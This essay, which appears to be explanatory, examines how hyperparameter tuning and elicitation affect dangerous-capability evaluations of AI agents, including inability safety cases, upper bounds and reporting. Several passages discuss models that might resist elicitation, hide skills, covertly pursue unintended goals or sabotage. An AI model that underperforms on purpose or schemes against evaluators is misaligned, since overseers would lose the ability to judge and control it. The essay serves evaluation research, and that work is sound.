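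The next table compares METR's results with others from Zhou and colleagues. None of these comparisons was designed to isolate hyperparameters.

| What changed | Test | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's post-training | METR's agent tasks | 5% | 30% |
| Prompts, tools and choosing among eight actions | METR's agent tasks | 30% | 38% |
| The training tasks and how a program checked them | Zhou and colleagues' web tasks | 14.0% | 44.9% |
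| One attempt or four, with no further training | Zhou and colleagues' calculation tasks | 20.3% | 43.8% |

Training data had a large effect in the web-browsing experiment. Two versions of the agent started from the same model, which solved 16.2% of the tasks, and each trained on 800 tasks that the model had generated. In the weaker version, the model wrote tasks without first exploring the environment and judged its own success. In the stronger version, it explored first and wrote a program to check each answer. The weaker version ended slightly worse than the starting model, while the stronger one scored almost three times as high. A search over learning rates might have helped the weaker version somewhat, but it couldn't have fixed tasks that were impossible to complete.

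The number of training tasks mattered as well. On the calculation tests, collecting more attempts at the same 200 training tasks slightly lowered the model's score on new tasks, but with 800 training tasks, more attempts steadily raised the score. An evaluator with only 200 tasks could use more computing power, see no benefit and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

Better tools don't always raise the score. In METR's tests, GPT-4 did noticeably worse with two publicly available agent programs than with METR's own basic one. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, a browsing tool helped with biology, but in hacking it found useful information only 4% of the time. If evaluators add a tool and change the training settings at the same time, they can't tell which caused an improvement.

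Extra attempts can raise scores as much as training does. On the calculation tasks, the untrained model solved 43.8% when given four attempts, almost the same as the 43.2% it solved in one attempt after online training. On this test, an attacker who can check each answer and try again would therefore find the untrained model about as useful as a single attempt from the trained one. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' safety experiment, choosing the best of up to 10,000 answers from the original model gained 2.722, compared with 2.117 for the best GRPO run.

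The benefit of extra attempts depends on whether the model keeps making the same mistakes. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a hacking challenge within k attempts as

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some open-source software in private could afford that many, but one attacking a live system would risk detection long before the 367th.

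## Does a low score show that the agent cannot do the task?

A low score shows that an agent failed under the conditions of one test. A claim of inability is much stronger. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), an inability argument is meant to prove that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. An evaluator has to make several further assumptions to draw that conclusion from a low score, and at least one of them lacks evidence if nobody has tuned the agent's settings.

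*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being completely absent from a model, partly present, and robustly present. Failing most of a test is good evidence that the capability was not robustly present in the agent. But a safety decision may depend on the capability being completely absent, because an attacker may be able to use a skill that works once in a hundred attempts.

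### The premises of an inability claim

The inference from a low score to an inability claim needs four premises:

1. The training method could have found the skill.
2. The settings were close to the best available.
3. The test represents the dangerous task.
4. The people who might misuse the system would do no better than the evaluator.

Some training methods can't find certain skills at any setting. Plain PPO has no memory, for example, and GRPO learns nothing from the reward when every attempt in a group fails. Redwood Research lists other ordinary failures in language models. Human demonstrations are expensive, so an evaluator may have too few of them. A model may also do better with strategies no human would use, in which case training it to imitate people holds it back. Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* points out that reinforcement learning can train a model on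 tasks the evaluator can check but not demonstrate, provided the model sometimes succeeds. A model might also resist elicitation, so that even well-tuned training fails to bring out a skill.

A suitable method can still fail with unsuitable settings. A single run with default settings is no evidence that those settings were close to the best, because the evaluator has no other settings to compare them with. A search over settings provides some evidence, but only about the range it covered. Tholl and colleagues tried 648 settings for their network defenders, and their second search then chose values outside the first search's range.

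The test may also represent the real task poorly. If an agent answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, an evaluator can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. But Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that real tasks don't come from such a set, and that a less constrained setting may allow approaches the evaluator never tested.

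This problem is worse when the evaluator tests only a skill that the dangerous task supposedly requires. Google DeepMind took this approach in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing unintended objectives. Tests on proxy tasks suggested it lacked at least one of these.

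*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives examples of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. These were accidents, but they show that someone with the right access can do great damage without hiding anything, so a low score for stealth doesn't rule out severe harm.

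Running more tests helps less if they share a weakness. DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either skill, so it fails only if both results are wrong. If each result had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the safety case, objects that both results depend on the same proxy-test method. A flaw in that method could make both wrong, so the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 10%. Similarly, if an evaluator trains agents for five hacking tests with the same default settings, one bad learning rate could cause low scores on all five.

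The premise about real actors is false if attackers have more computing power, better training data or more time than the evaluator. It can also become false when somebody publishes a better training method.

Even fairly secure premises leave a lot of doubt when the conclusion depends on all of them. If an evaluator is 90% confident in each of the four, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In the other 34% of cases, the low score doesn't show that the agent is harmless, though it may be.

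### Can an evaluation set an upper limit?

When an agent succeeds at a task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can establish such lower bounds, but argue that they can't establish upper bounds, mainly because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has brought out a system's best performance. More training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn a failure into a success. They consider this a fundamental limit on any approach that judges capabilities from observed behaviour, so more thorough testing would not remove it.

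For hyperparameters, the argument follows from the definition of a maximum. If H is the collection of settings that the evaluator tried,

highest M(A, T, h) for h in H ≤ highest M(A, T, h) for any possible h

where M is the true average score. Adding settings to H can raise the left side or leave it unchanged, but the evaluator never observes the right side.

Repeated failures can put an upper limit on a fixed agent's success rate. By the "rule of three", if an agent fails all of n independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 128 failures, the limit is about 2.3%. This limit applies only to that agent, with those tools, on tasks like those in the test. If the evaluator retrains the agent with a different learning rate, the 128 failures are not direct evidence about the new agent.

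A failed test can still be useful evidence even if it doesn't set a strict limit on what the agent can do. DeepMind's outside reviewers tried to measure the strength of such evidence by comparing how likely a test result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A low score is stronger evidence of inability when the training was more likely to bring out the skill. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent could learn a dangerous skill with good training. If default settings would bring out a learnable skill only 30% of the time, a failure reduces the 50% to about 41%. If a thorough search would bring it out 95% of the time, a failure reduces the 50% to about 5%.

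The evaluator needs a basis for the 30% or the 95%, such as experiments like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who hid a skill in a model and measured how often training recovered it. But as Redwood Research notes, such experiments can only test recovery up to a level of performance that researchers can already observe. They don't show how often training would miss a skill that nobody has managed to bring out. The two reviewers who tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence in this way found the exercise valuable for examining the argument, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

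In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) accept Barnett and Thiergart's concern as valid but propose that policymakers work around it by treating scores as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin.

An example from Bowen and colleagues shows why the size of the margin between a model's score and the danger threshold matters. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. Two models scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. For illustration, they supposed that any score above 60% would be unacceptable, and concluded that Claude and Gemini might be safe even if their developers published the weights. But Claude's 55% is a lower bound on its ability, and it is only five points below the threshold. Whether that margin is enough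 depends on how far the score would rise with better elicitation, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators can't determine. Bowen and colleagues do warn against treating their numbers as definitive.

Redwood Research defines the bound differently, as the best performance a particular group of people could get from a model, rather than the best anyone could ever get. A team of testers stands in for that group, and its result is a reasonable upper bound if the team is more capable than the group. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. For reinforcement learning, the comparison also has to cover computing power and tuning, because a large team that trains one agent with default settings could do worse than one amateur who trains fifty with different settings.

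This kind of bound holds only while the model and the conditions of its use stay the same. When training methods improve, the developer can repeat the evaluation if the model is still on the developer's own servers. Models with public weights are harder to deal with. Redwood Research doubts that any team could substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

Barnett and Thiergart only partly disagree with this. They say that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they think that evaluations in late 2024 were extremely likely to miss important threats or under-elicit the model. The dispute about misuse is therefore mainly over whether evaluators outperform attackers, and an evaluator who used untuned default settings has little basis for claiming to do so.

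### Does heavy training reveal a capability or create one?

An evaluator who trains a model heavily can make the opposite mistake and overestimate what the original model could do. If a model fails a virology test, then passes after training on a billion words of virology papers, the training may have taught it virology rather than revealed a hidden skill. Critics can object that the high score describes a system that the evaluator created. If they are right, the low score from before the training might be the correct one.

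Hubinger's post defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. But it says that an evaluation using reinforcement learning tests whether the model can do the task after being trained on it specifically. A model might pass the second test but not the first.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, by which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Trying can mean only that doing the task is the best explanation of the system's output, as opposed to, say, refusing or imitating a weaker model, so it needn't involve a conscious intention. The framework also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A low score shows poor performance, but that alone doesn't show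 that the agent lacks the competence.

On this definition, three kinds of system come out differently.

An agent trained from scratch gets all its skill from training, so the objection is true but irrelevant, because the evaluator wants to know what someone could train with the algorithm. One trained network may be unable to do a task that another network trained with the same algorithm can do. The car-parking agent, for example, couldn't parallel park until the researchers retrained it with other settings.

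Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the skill. For example, the prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, if training on a single demonstration restores good coding, the model must already have had most of the skill, because one demonstration can't contain everything a model needs to know about writing code.

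The number of training examples is an imperfect guide to whether training taught a skill or revealed it, because some tasks teach less per example. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to recover most of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, although the model already had the skill. Improvement on tasks outside the training examples is better evidence. In their experiments, training on one group of problems also restored performance on clearly different groups and unlocked skills that the researchers had hidden behind other passwords. The training could hardly have taught skills that its examples didn't cover.

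**A model given a large new dataset.** If a developer removes hazardous biology documents before training a model, and someone later trains the model on thousands of them, much of what it then knows is new. Greenblatt and colleagues also treat very large training runs as teaching new capabilities. The original model would not have answered correctly however hard it tried, so the claim that it lacked the capability is correct by Harding and Sharadin's definition. That is not very reassuring if the weights are public and the documents are easy to find, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat the training.

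### Why reinforcement learning is a difficult case

Reinforcement learning on a language model may use only the model's own attempts and a reward, with no new documents. Researchers disagree about whether it can create capabilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions. Those who think it only reveals existing skills point out that a model receives no reward for a solution it never produces. They also cite studies in which training raised the success rate for a single attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in many attempts. Researchers on the other side have found that trained models can combine simple skills in ways the original model could not.

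Wang and colleagues support the second position with a calculation. If a task has five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Slightly more than doubling the success rate on each step therefore makes the model about 69 times as likely to complete the task.

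They tested the idea on invented algebra problems so that the models could not have seen the answers before. They trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain tracked the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The trained models also found solutions that the original models could not.

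Whether this counts as a new capability depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. Wang and colleagues treat a task as effectively impossible if the success rate is below about 2.3%, the upper limit after 128 failures. But a model with a 0.24% success rate on the five-step task would have about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. A researcher who allowed 1,000 attempts would probably say that training had improved an existing skill.

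Many attacks consist of several steps, so an agent could score zero on whole attacks even though it is fairly good at each step. An evaluator can test the steps separately and, if the whole attack never earns a reward, train the agent on each one. Multiplying the success rates of the steps to estimate the success rate of the whole attack assumes that the steps are independent. If the same weakness causes failures at every step, the agent will complete the whole attack more often than the product suggests.

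Wang and colleagues also found that training could make a model worse at some problems while raising its average reward. So if an evaluator trains a model on a mixture of hacking tasks and watches only the average, more training could lower the model's score on the dangerous task without the evaluator noticing.

### Misuse by people and systems acting alone

The risk of misuse by people depends on whether the people of concern could get dangerous performance with the access, data, money and time they have. An attack does the same harm whether training revealed the skill or created it. The distinction still affects the cost, because far more people can unlock a skill with one example than can afford a million-dollar training run.

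How much an evaluator should train the agent therefore depends on what access people will have to the model. If users can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, heavy training by the evaluator may greatly overstate what those users could do. If the developer lets customers train the model, the evaluation should include that training and any safeguards on it. If attackers could steal the weights, or the developer plans to publish them, the evaluator should expect attackers to train the model on the task they care about. A low score from an untuned agent is weakest as evidence of inability in this last case.

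For a system acting on its own, the relevant capabilities are those it could use once deployed, with its tools, memory and the information it encounters, without anyone training it for the task. A skill that would require training on a large new dataset is less relevant, unless the system could arrange that training itself. But what human attackers could elicit is no longer an upper bound on what the system could do. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system acting on its own might use capabilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit. Bowen and colleagues limit their proposal mainly to misuse for a related reason, and acknowledge that capability evaluations alone may provide little information about a model that behaves deceptively.

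Deployment can also add abilities that the tested model lacked. Language models can learn from their context without any change to their weights, so a model that failed part of a task in a short test might learn that part during a long job. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this kind of doubt about DeepMind's safety case as unresolved and rates it high, because tools, memory and accumulated context might give the model stealth it lacked in testing. The paper says there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on safeguards that would work even if the model were capable.

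An agent trained from scratch can be easier to judge in this respect. If its developer freezes its weights and it has no memory between episodes, it can't learn anything further after deployment. Enough failures on realistic tasks then support the claim that this agent can't do the task, but not that another agent trained with the same algorithm and better settings would also be unable to do it.

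## How much tuning should an evaluation do before it makes a capability claim?

No single amount of tuning is enough for every evaluation. Shah and colleagues point out that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so "there is no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do, and they leave the question open. For a claim that an agent falls short of a danger threshold, a sensible minimum is to try as many settings as a plausible attacker could. The evaluator should then keep searching until the best score has almost stopped rising, and leave a safety margin for improvements the search could have missed.

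### Choosing a budget

An evaluator can match an attacker's effort by trying as many settings as the attacker could afford. If each run costs $500, an attacker with $20,000 could try 40. But the evaluator has to guess the attacker's money and skill, and could compensate by doing more tuning than any attacker probably would. Shah and colleagues consider that too conservative and a poor use of effort. Their objection seems weaker for agents in small simulators, where extra trials mostly use cheap computer time, than for large language models, where every run is expensive.

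An evaluator who tunes until the gains level off doesn't need to guess how much tuning attackers could do. For example, the evaluator could keep doubling the number of trials until a doubling raises the score by less than two percentage points. But each doubling requires as many new trials as all the earlier ones combined, and the gains may level off only because the search covered the wrong settings. The evaluator should also choose the stopping rule before starting, since a developer keen to release a system might otherwise stop as soon as the score looked safe.

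Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every system in a comparison the same tuning budget and the same search space (the range of values the search may try). This suits questions such as whether a new model is more dangerous than existing ones. It doesn't show whether any of the models is below a fixed threshold, because an evaluator can under-tune them all equally.

A fixed budget with a safety margin is the easiest plan to schedule and pay for. But the evaluator has to estimate the right margin from the search itself, because no published gap applies to the task.

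For language-model agents, the evaluator can also use the remaining failures to decide when to stop tuning. If the agent formats commands wrongly or gives up with most of its time left, a little more training or a better prompt would probably fix this, so the evaluator should continue. If it misunderstands a difficult technical idea even after serious attempts to train it, stopping is more reasonable. The evaluator should work on these failures using practice tasks and keep the final test tasks separate. A second team can then try to beat the result.

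### What the laboratories' policies require

Some developers build a margin into their policies so that a warning comes before a model reaches a dangerous level. Shah and colleagues describe margins measured in months or in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as training compute. The developer looks for a test result that would show the model is still that far from the threshold, so that there is time to prepare safeguards.

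Such margins are hard to measure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included a sixfold scaling buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but began tracking these omissions. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing elicitation.

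The UK AI Security Institute puts the effect of better elicitation as equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so even an accurate sixfold buffer might not cover poor elicitation. If the first test under-elicited the model, the shortfall could use up a buffer meant to cover growth between tests.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Whether a model is far enough away depends partly on how much its score could rise with more tuning. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes regular Risk Reports and a process for external review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the rewritten policy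 as relying on flexibility and a "strong argument". If so, Anthropic has to argue that its elicitation was adequate, and outside reviewers would need the tuning records to check that argument.

Under the rules OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level, which could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release.

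A developer can also add safeguards before the evaluation is complete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this in August 2026. Its Astra model did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused work on Astra that did not meet them, while testing continued. Anthropic took a similar approach in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

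With this approach, the evaluator only has to judge whether the model could plausibly perform at a dangerous level, not find its best performance. But the developer may end up restricting a harmless system. The approach also works only if early results are high enough to cause concern, and an agent with badly chosen default settings might score too low for anyone to look further.

### The arithmetic of random search

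Random search draws each setting independently from the search space. If a fraction q of the space is good enough, the chance that at least one of n trials lands in it is

chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For the top 5% of the space, 59 trials give 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The table shows the chance for other budgets.

| Trials | Chance of a setting in the top 5% | Chance of a setting in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
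| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | nearly 100% | 95% |

An evaluation that only matches one attacker's tuning budget may still tune too little. By the same formula, a group that tries 40 settings has a 33% chance of finding a top-1% setting, but if ten groups each try 40 independently (400 trials in total), the chance that at least one group finds such a setting is 98%. Everyone else can then use that group's settings if it shares them.

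The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula, so 59 trials are as likely to reach the top 5% with eleven hyperparameters as with two. But a setting in the top 5% of the search space can still be useless, because its score may be far below the best possible. If only one setting in 1,000 lets the agent learn the task, nearly all of the top 5% score zero, and 59 trials have about a 6% chance of finding one that works.

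Good settings can be this rare when several hyperparameters have to be right together. If an agent learns only when each of five hyperparameters is in the best third of its range, just one setting in 243 qualifies. The chance of finding one in 59 trials is about 22%, and a 95% chance would take 727 trials.

The result also depends on how the evaluator draws the values. If the learning rate can be anything from 0.000001 to 0.01 and every value is equally likely, only about 1% of draws fall below 0.0001. If the evaluator draws on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step is equally likely, half fall below 0.0001. An agent that needs a low learning rate would probably fail in the first search and succeed in the second, even though both cover the same range.

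Finally, the evaluator may try a good setting without recognising it. A single unlucky seed can make a good setting look poor, so the chance of choosing a top setting is lower than the 95% chance of trying one.

### What different searches cost

Random search is only one way to use a tuning budget. The next table compares four methods by the number of full-length training runs they need with one seed per setting. Using five seeds multiplies each number of runs by five.

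| Method | How it works | Example cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | Tries every combination of listed values | 2,187 runs for seven hyperparameters with three values each | Every extra hyperparameter multiplies the cost |
| Random search | Draws settings at random and trains each to the end | 59 runs for a 95% chance of trying a top-5% setting | Spends as much on bad settings as on good ones |
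| Multi-fidelity search | Starts many short runs and extends the best | 7 runs' worth of training for 27 settings | Can drop agents that learn slowly at first |
| Population-based training | Trains a group of agents together, copies the better ones and changes their settings | 16 runs for a group of 16 | Tries fewer starting settings for the same cost |

Grid search quickly becomes impractical. With three values for each of the 11 PPO hyperparameters that Eimer and colleagues varied, a full grid would need 177,147 runs.

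The multi-fidelity example uses as much computing as seven full runs, split across three stages. The evaluator first trains 27 settings for a ninth of the full length, which takes the equivalent of three full runs. The best nine continue to a third of the full length, which takes two more, and the best three continue to the end, which takes another two. Training all 27 to the end would have taken almost four times as much computing.

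Choosing settings from short training runs works only if early scores predict final ones, which they may not do on a long attack with a rare reward. An evaluator can test this by also training a few of the rejected settings to the end. If one of them finishes with a higher score than the selected settings, the evaluator should have used longer runs to choose between them.

Population-based training can change an agent's settings during a run, for example by lowering the learning rate once the agent has learned the basics. If an evaluator has enough computers to train the whole group at once, the method takes about as long as a single run. Eimer and colleagues found that one version, PB2, made little use of this flexibility in their simpler experiments. With larger search spaces, it usually changed the settings at most once. They add that another version, which did poorly on their robots,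 would probably do much better with a larger budget.

The software that chooses the next settings adds little computing time. In the harder experiments, the slowest method took under two minutes on average for a budget of 16 runs and less than two hours for 64. The others took under five minutes for either budget. An evaluator can therefore choose a method mainly by how well it uses training runs.

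### A worked example near the threshold

In another invented example, an agent counts as dangerous if it can break into at least 50% of practice networks. The evaluator trains an agent with default settings, then runs a random search over other settings. After 10, 20 and 40 trials, the evaluator retests the best setting so far on new seeds.

| Trials | Networks broken into | Gain since the previous row |
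|---|---|---|
| 0 (default settings) | 12% | |
| 10 | 31% | 19 points |
| 20 | 38% | 7 points |
| 40 | 41% | 3 points |

An evaluator who reported only the default score would claim a margin of 38 points. After 40 trials, the margin is 9. Doubling the trials from 10 to 20 added 7 points, and doubling them again added 3, or three-sevenths as much. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, the next doublings will add about 1.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points. The total still to come is

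3 × (3/7) / (1 − 3/7) = 2.25 points

so the score would level off near 43%, which is below the threshold.

This forecast depends on two small gains, so a small measurement error can change it a lot. If the score after 40 trials had been 43% instead of 41%, the last two gains would have been 7 and 5 points, and the same calculation would give a limit of about 55%, above the threshold. A two-point error could easily happen, since a score of 41% measured over 200 independent attacks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Attacks by the same trained agent probably aren't independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

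A margin should allow for this uncertainty as well as for further tuning. Adding the forecast gain of 2.25 points and two standard errors (about 7 points in total) to the 41% gives roughly 50%, which leaves no margin for settings outside the search.

Widening the search space could invalidate the forecast. Suppose the attacks take 500 steps and the evaluator fixed the discount factor at 0.99, which gives such a distant reward almost no weight. Adding the discount factor to the search might raise the best score to 58%. The evaluator could not have predicted this from the earlier curve, because every run behind it used a discount factor of 0.99.

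The search could also have missed a good setting within the space it covered. If 1% of the settings would take the agent past the threshold, 40 random trials would miss all of them 67% of the time, and the evaluator would still see the score level off.

The evaluator can at least check whether the best hyperparameter values are at the edge of the ranges searched, as the best entropy coefficient was when Simon and colleagues tuned plain PPO. If so, the evaluator should widen the range and keep searching, and not count the levelling-off in the old range as evidence about the new one.

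### How a search can overstate the score

Tuning can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and the evaluator averages each over five seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected amount by which the highest average exceeds the true value is

excess = m × σ / √k

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, k is the number of seeds per setting, and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are settings. For 20 settings with five seeds each, m is about 1.87, so the best setting's score is about 1.87 / √5, or 0.84, standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the score is 8.4 points too high. An agent that really breaks into 45% of networks could easily appear to pass a 50% threshold, and the developer might restrict it unnecessarily.

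The excess would be 18.7 points with one seed per setting and 4.2 points with 20. It is usually smaller when some settings really are better than others, because more of the top-scoring setting's lead then comes from a real difference in performance.

Eimer and colleagues recommend choosing settings on one set of seeds and reporting the score on another. In their tests, they tuned PPO on Acrobot, where lower scores are better, with a budget of ten full training runs. With a single tuning seed, the settings chosen by DEHB averaged 71 during tuning but 341 on new seeds. Those chosen by random search averaged 78 during tuning and 137 on new seeds. Anyone comparing the tuning scores would have preferred DEHB, although random search did far better on new seeds.

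Using more seeds during tuning helped only up to a point. Random search's result on fresh seeds improved to 99 with three tuning seeds, then worsened to 117 with five. DEHB's result got steadily worse as seeds were added, reaching 465 with five. Eimer and colleagues conclude that averaging over more seeds can help but also makes the search harder. These comparisons are noisy, so they don't show that three is the right number for other tasks.

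When compute is fixed, running more seeds per setting also means trying fewer settings. An evaluator with enough compute for 100 training runs could test 20 settings with five seeds each, which gives a 64% chance of trying at least one setting in the top 5%. Testing 100 settings once each would raise that chance to over 99%, but which setting scored best would depend much more on luck. A compromise is to test 60 settings once each, then run the best five with eight more seeds each. The evaluator would still need to run the chosen setting with new seeds to get its final score.

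Evaluations should test agents on new tasks as well as new seeds. Eimer and colleagues also keep the environment variations used for tuning separate from those used for testing. For a hacking agent, this means tuning on one group of practice networks and reporting results on another, because settings can overfit to the networks used for tuning.

Retraining with fresh seeds measures how well a setting works on average, but if one of the five agents trained with it is unusually good, an attacker can keep that agent and discard the other four. The evaluator should therefore also save the best trained agent and test it, without retraining, on new networks. Its score will fall if it did well only because its original test networks happened to be easy, but will stay about the same if it learned a better way to attack. The evaluator should compare the score on the new networks with the threshold.

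### Tuning with more access than the agent would have

Fresh seeds don't prevent an overestimate if the evaluator tunes the agent under conditions that its user would never have. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, raise this problem for agents that keep learning after deployment. Researchers normally try each setting for the agent's whole lifetime in the environment where they will test it, and report the best result. That is possible in a simulator, but the operator of a water-treatment plant couldn't run it for years with each setting and then start over with the best one. The usual method therefore overstates what the agent could do in a real plant.

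Mesbahi and colleagues propose tuning on only k percent of the agent's lifetime, then fixing the settings for the whole test. In one experiment, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, while the environment scrambled part of its view every 10,000 steps. The researchers chose its settings based on its performance in the first 100,000 steps, or 1%. The agent learned quickly at first, but then its performance collapsed. The same happened in a pole-balancing task that never changed, so changes in the environment can't fully explain the collapse.

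The short tuning period favoured settings that gave fast early progress. For the paddle task, it selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. It also tended to select less exploration. Performance improved as the researchers raised k towards 100. Several changes to the learning algorithm, such as penalising weights that moved far from their starting values, also reduced the performance loss in some tasks.

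In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of its lifetime and run for the second. With settings tuned on 1% of its lifetime, it learned to walk faster than with the defaults, but learned almost nothing when the task changed to running. An evaluator who tunes on short runs could therefore make a long-lived agent look worse than it would with the default settings. Multi-fidelity search carries a similar risk.

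How far the argument applies to a hacking agent depends on what the attacker can practise on. If the agent has to learn while attacking a live network, the attacker can't try 40 settings, because the defenders would probably notice. A score from 40 full attempts on an identical practice network would therefore be too high. But if the target runs software that anyone can download, the attacker can build a copy and tune the agent there for as long as the budget allows before using it on the real target. In that case, full tuning is the realistic test. If the attacker's copy would be imperfect, the evaluator can tune the agent on one version of the network and test it on another, with differences similar to those between the copy and the target.

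### What a report should disclose

Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to report the search space, the search method and its settings, the score it tried to improve, all the seeds and the final hyperparameters. Researchers who reuse someone else's settings should say where they came from and how they were tuned. A capability evaluation should add the default score, the total computing and the best score at each budget, because readers need these to judge how much the search may have missed. The invented example could be reported like this:

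| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Search space | Learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with ranges for four other hyperparameters |
| Fixed settings | Discount factor of 0.99 and all other library defaults |
| Trials | 40, chosen by random search |
| Seeds | Five per setting for tuning, ten new ones for each reported score |
| Computing | 200 runs for tuning and 40 for testing, at $500 each, or $120,000 in total |
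| Default score | 12% |
| Tuned score | 41%, with a standard error of at least 3.5 points |
| Best score by budget | 31% after 10 trials, 38% after 20, 41% after 40 |

With this information, a reader could notice that the discount factor never changed and ask for another search. A reader who thinks attackers could run 400 trials could see that the evaluation stopped at 40. Readers couldn't check either detail if the report gave only the 41% figure.

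The evaluator should also limit the claim to what the search found, as in "The best agent we found in 40 trials broke into 41% of the test networks."

Full disclosure is risky when the agent is dangerous, because an attacker could use the winning settings without having to search for them. The developer can publish the budget, the scores and the ranges searched, and show the exact winning values only to outside reviewers. Withholding the default score or the number of trials would be harder to justify, since neither would help an attacker much.
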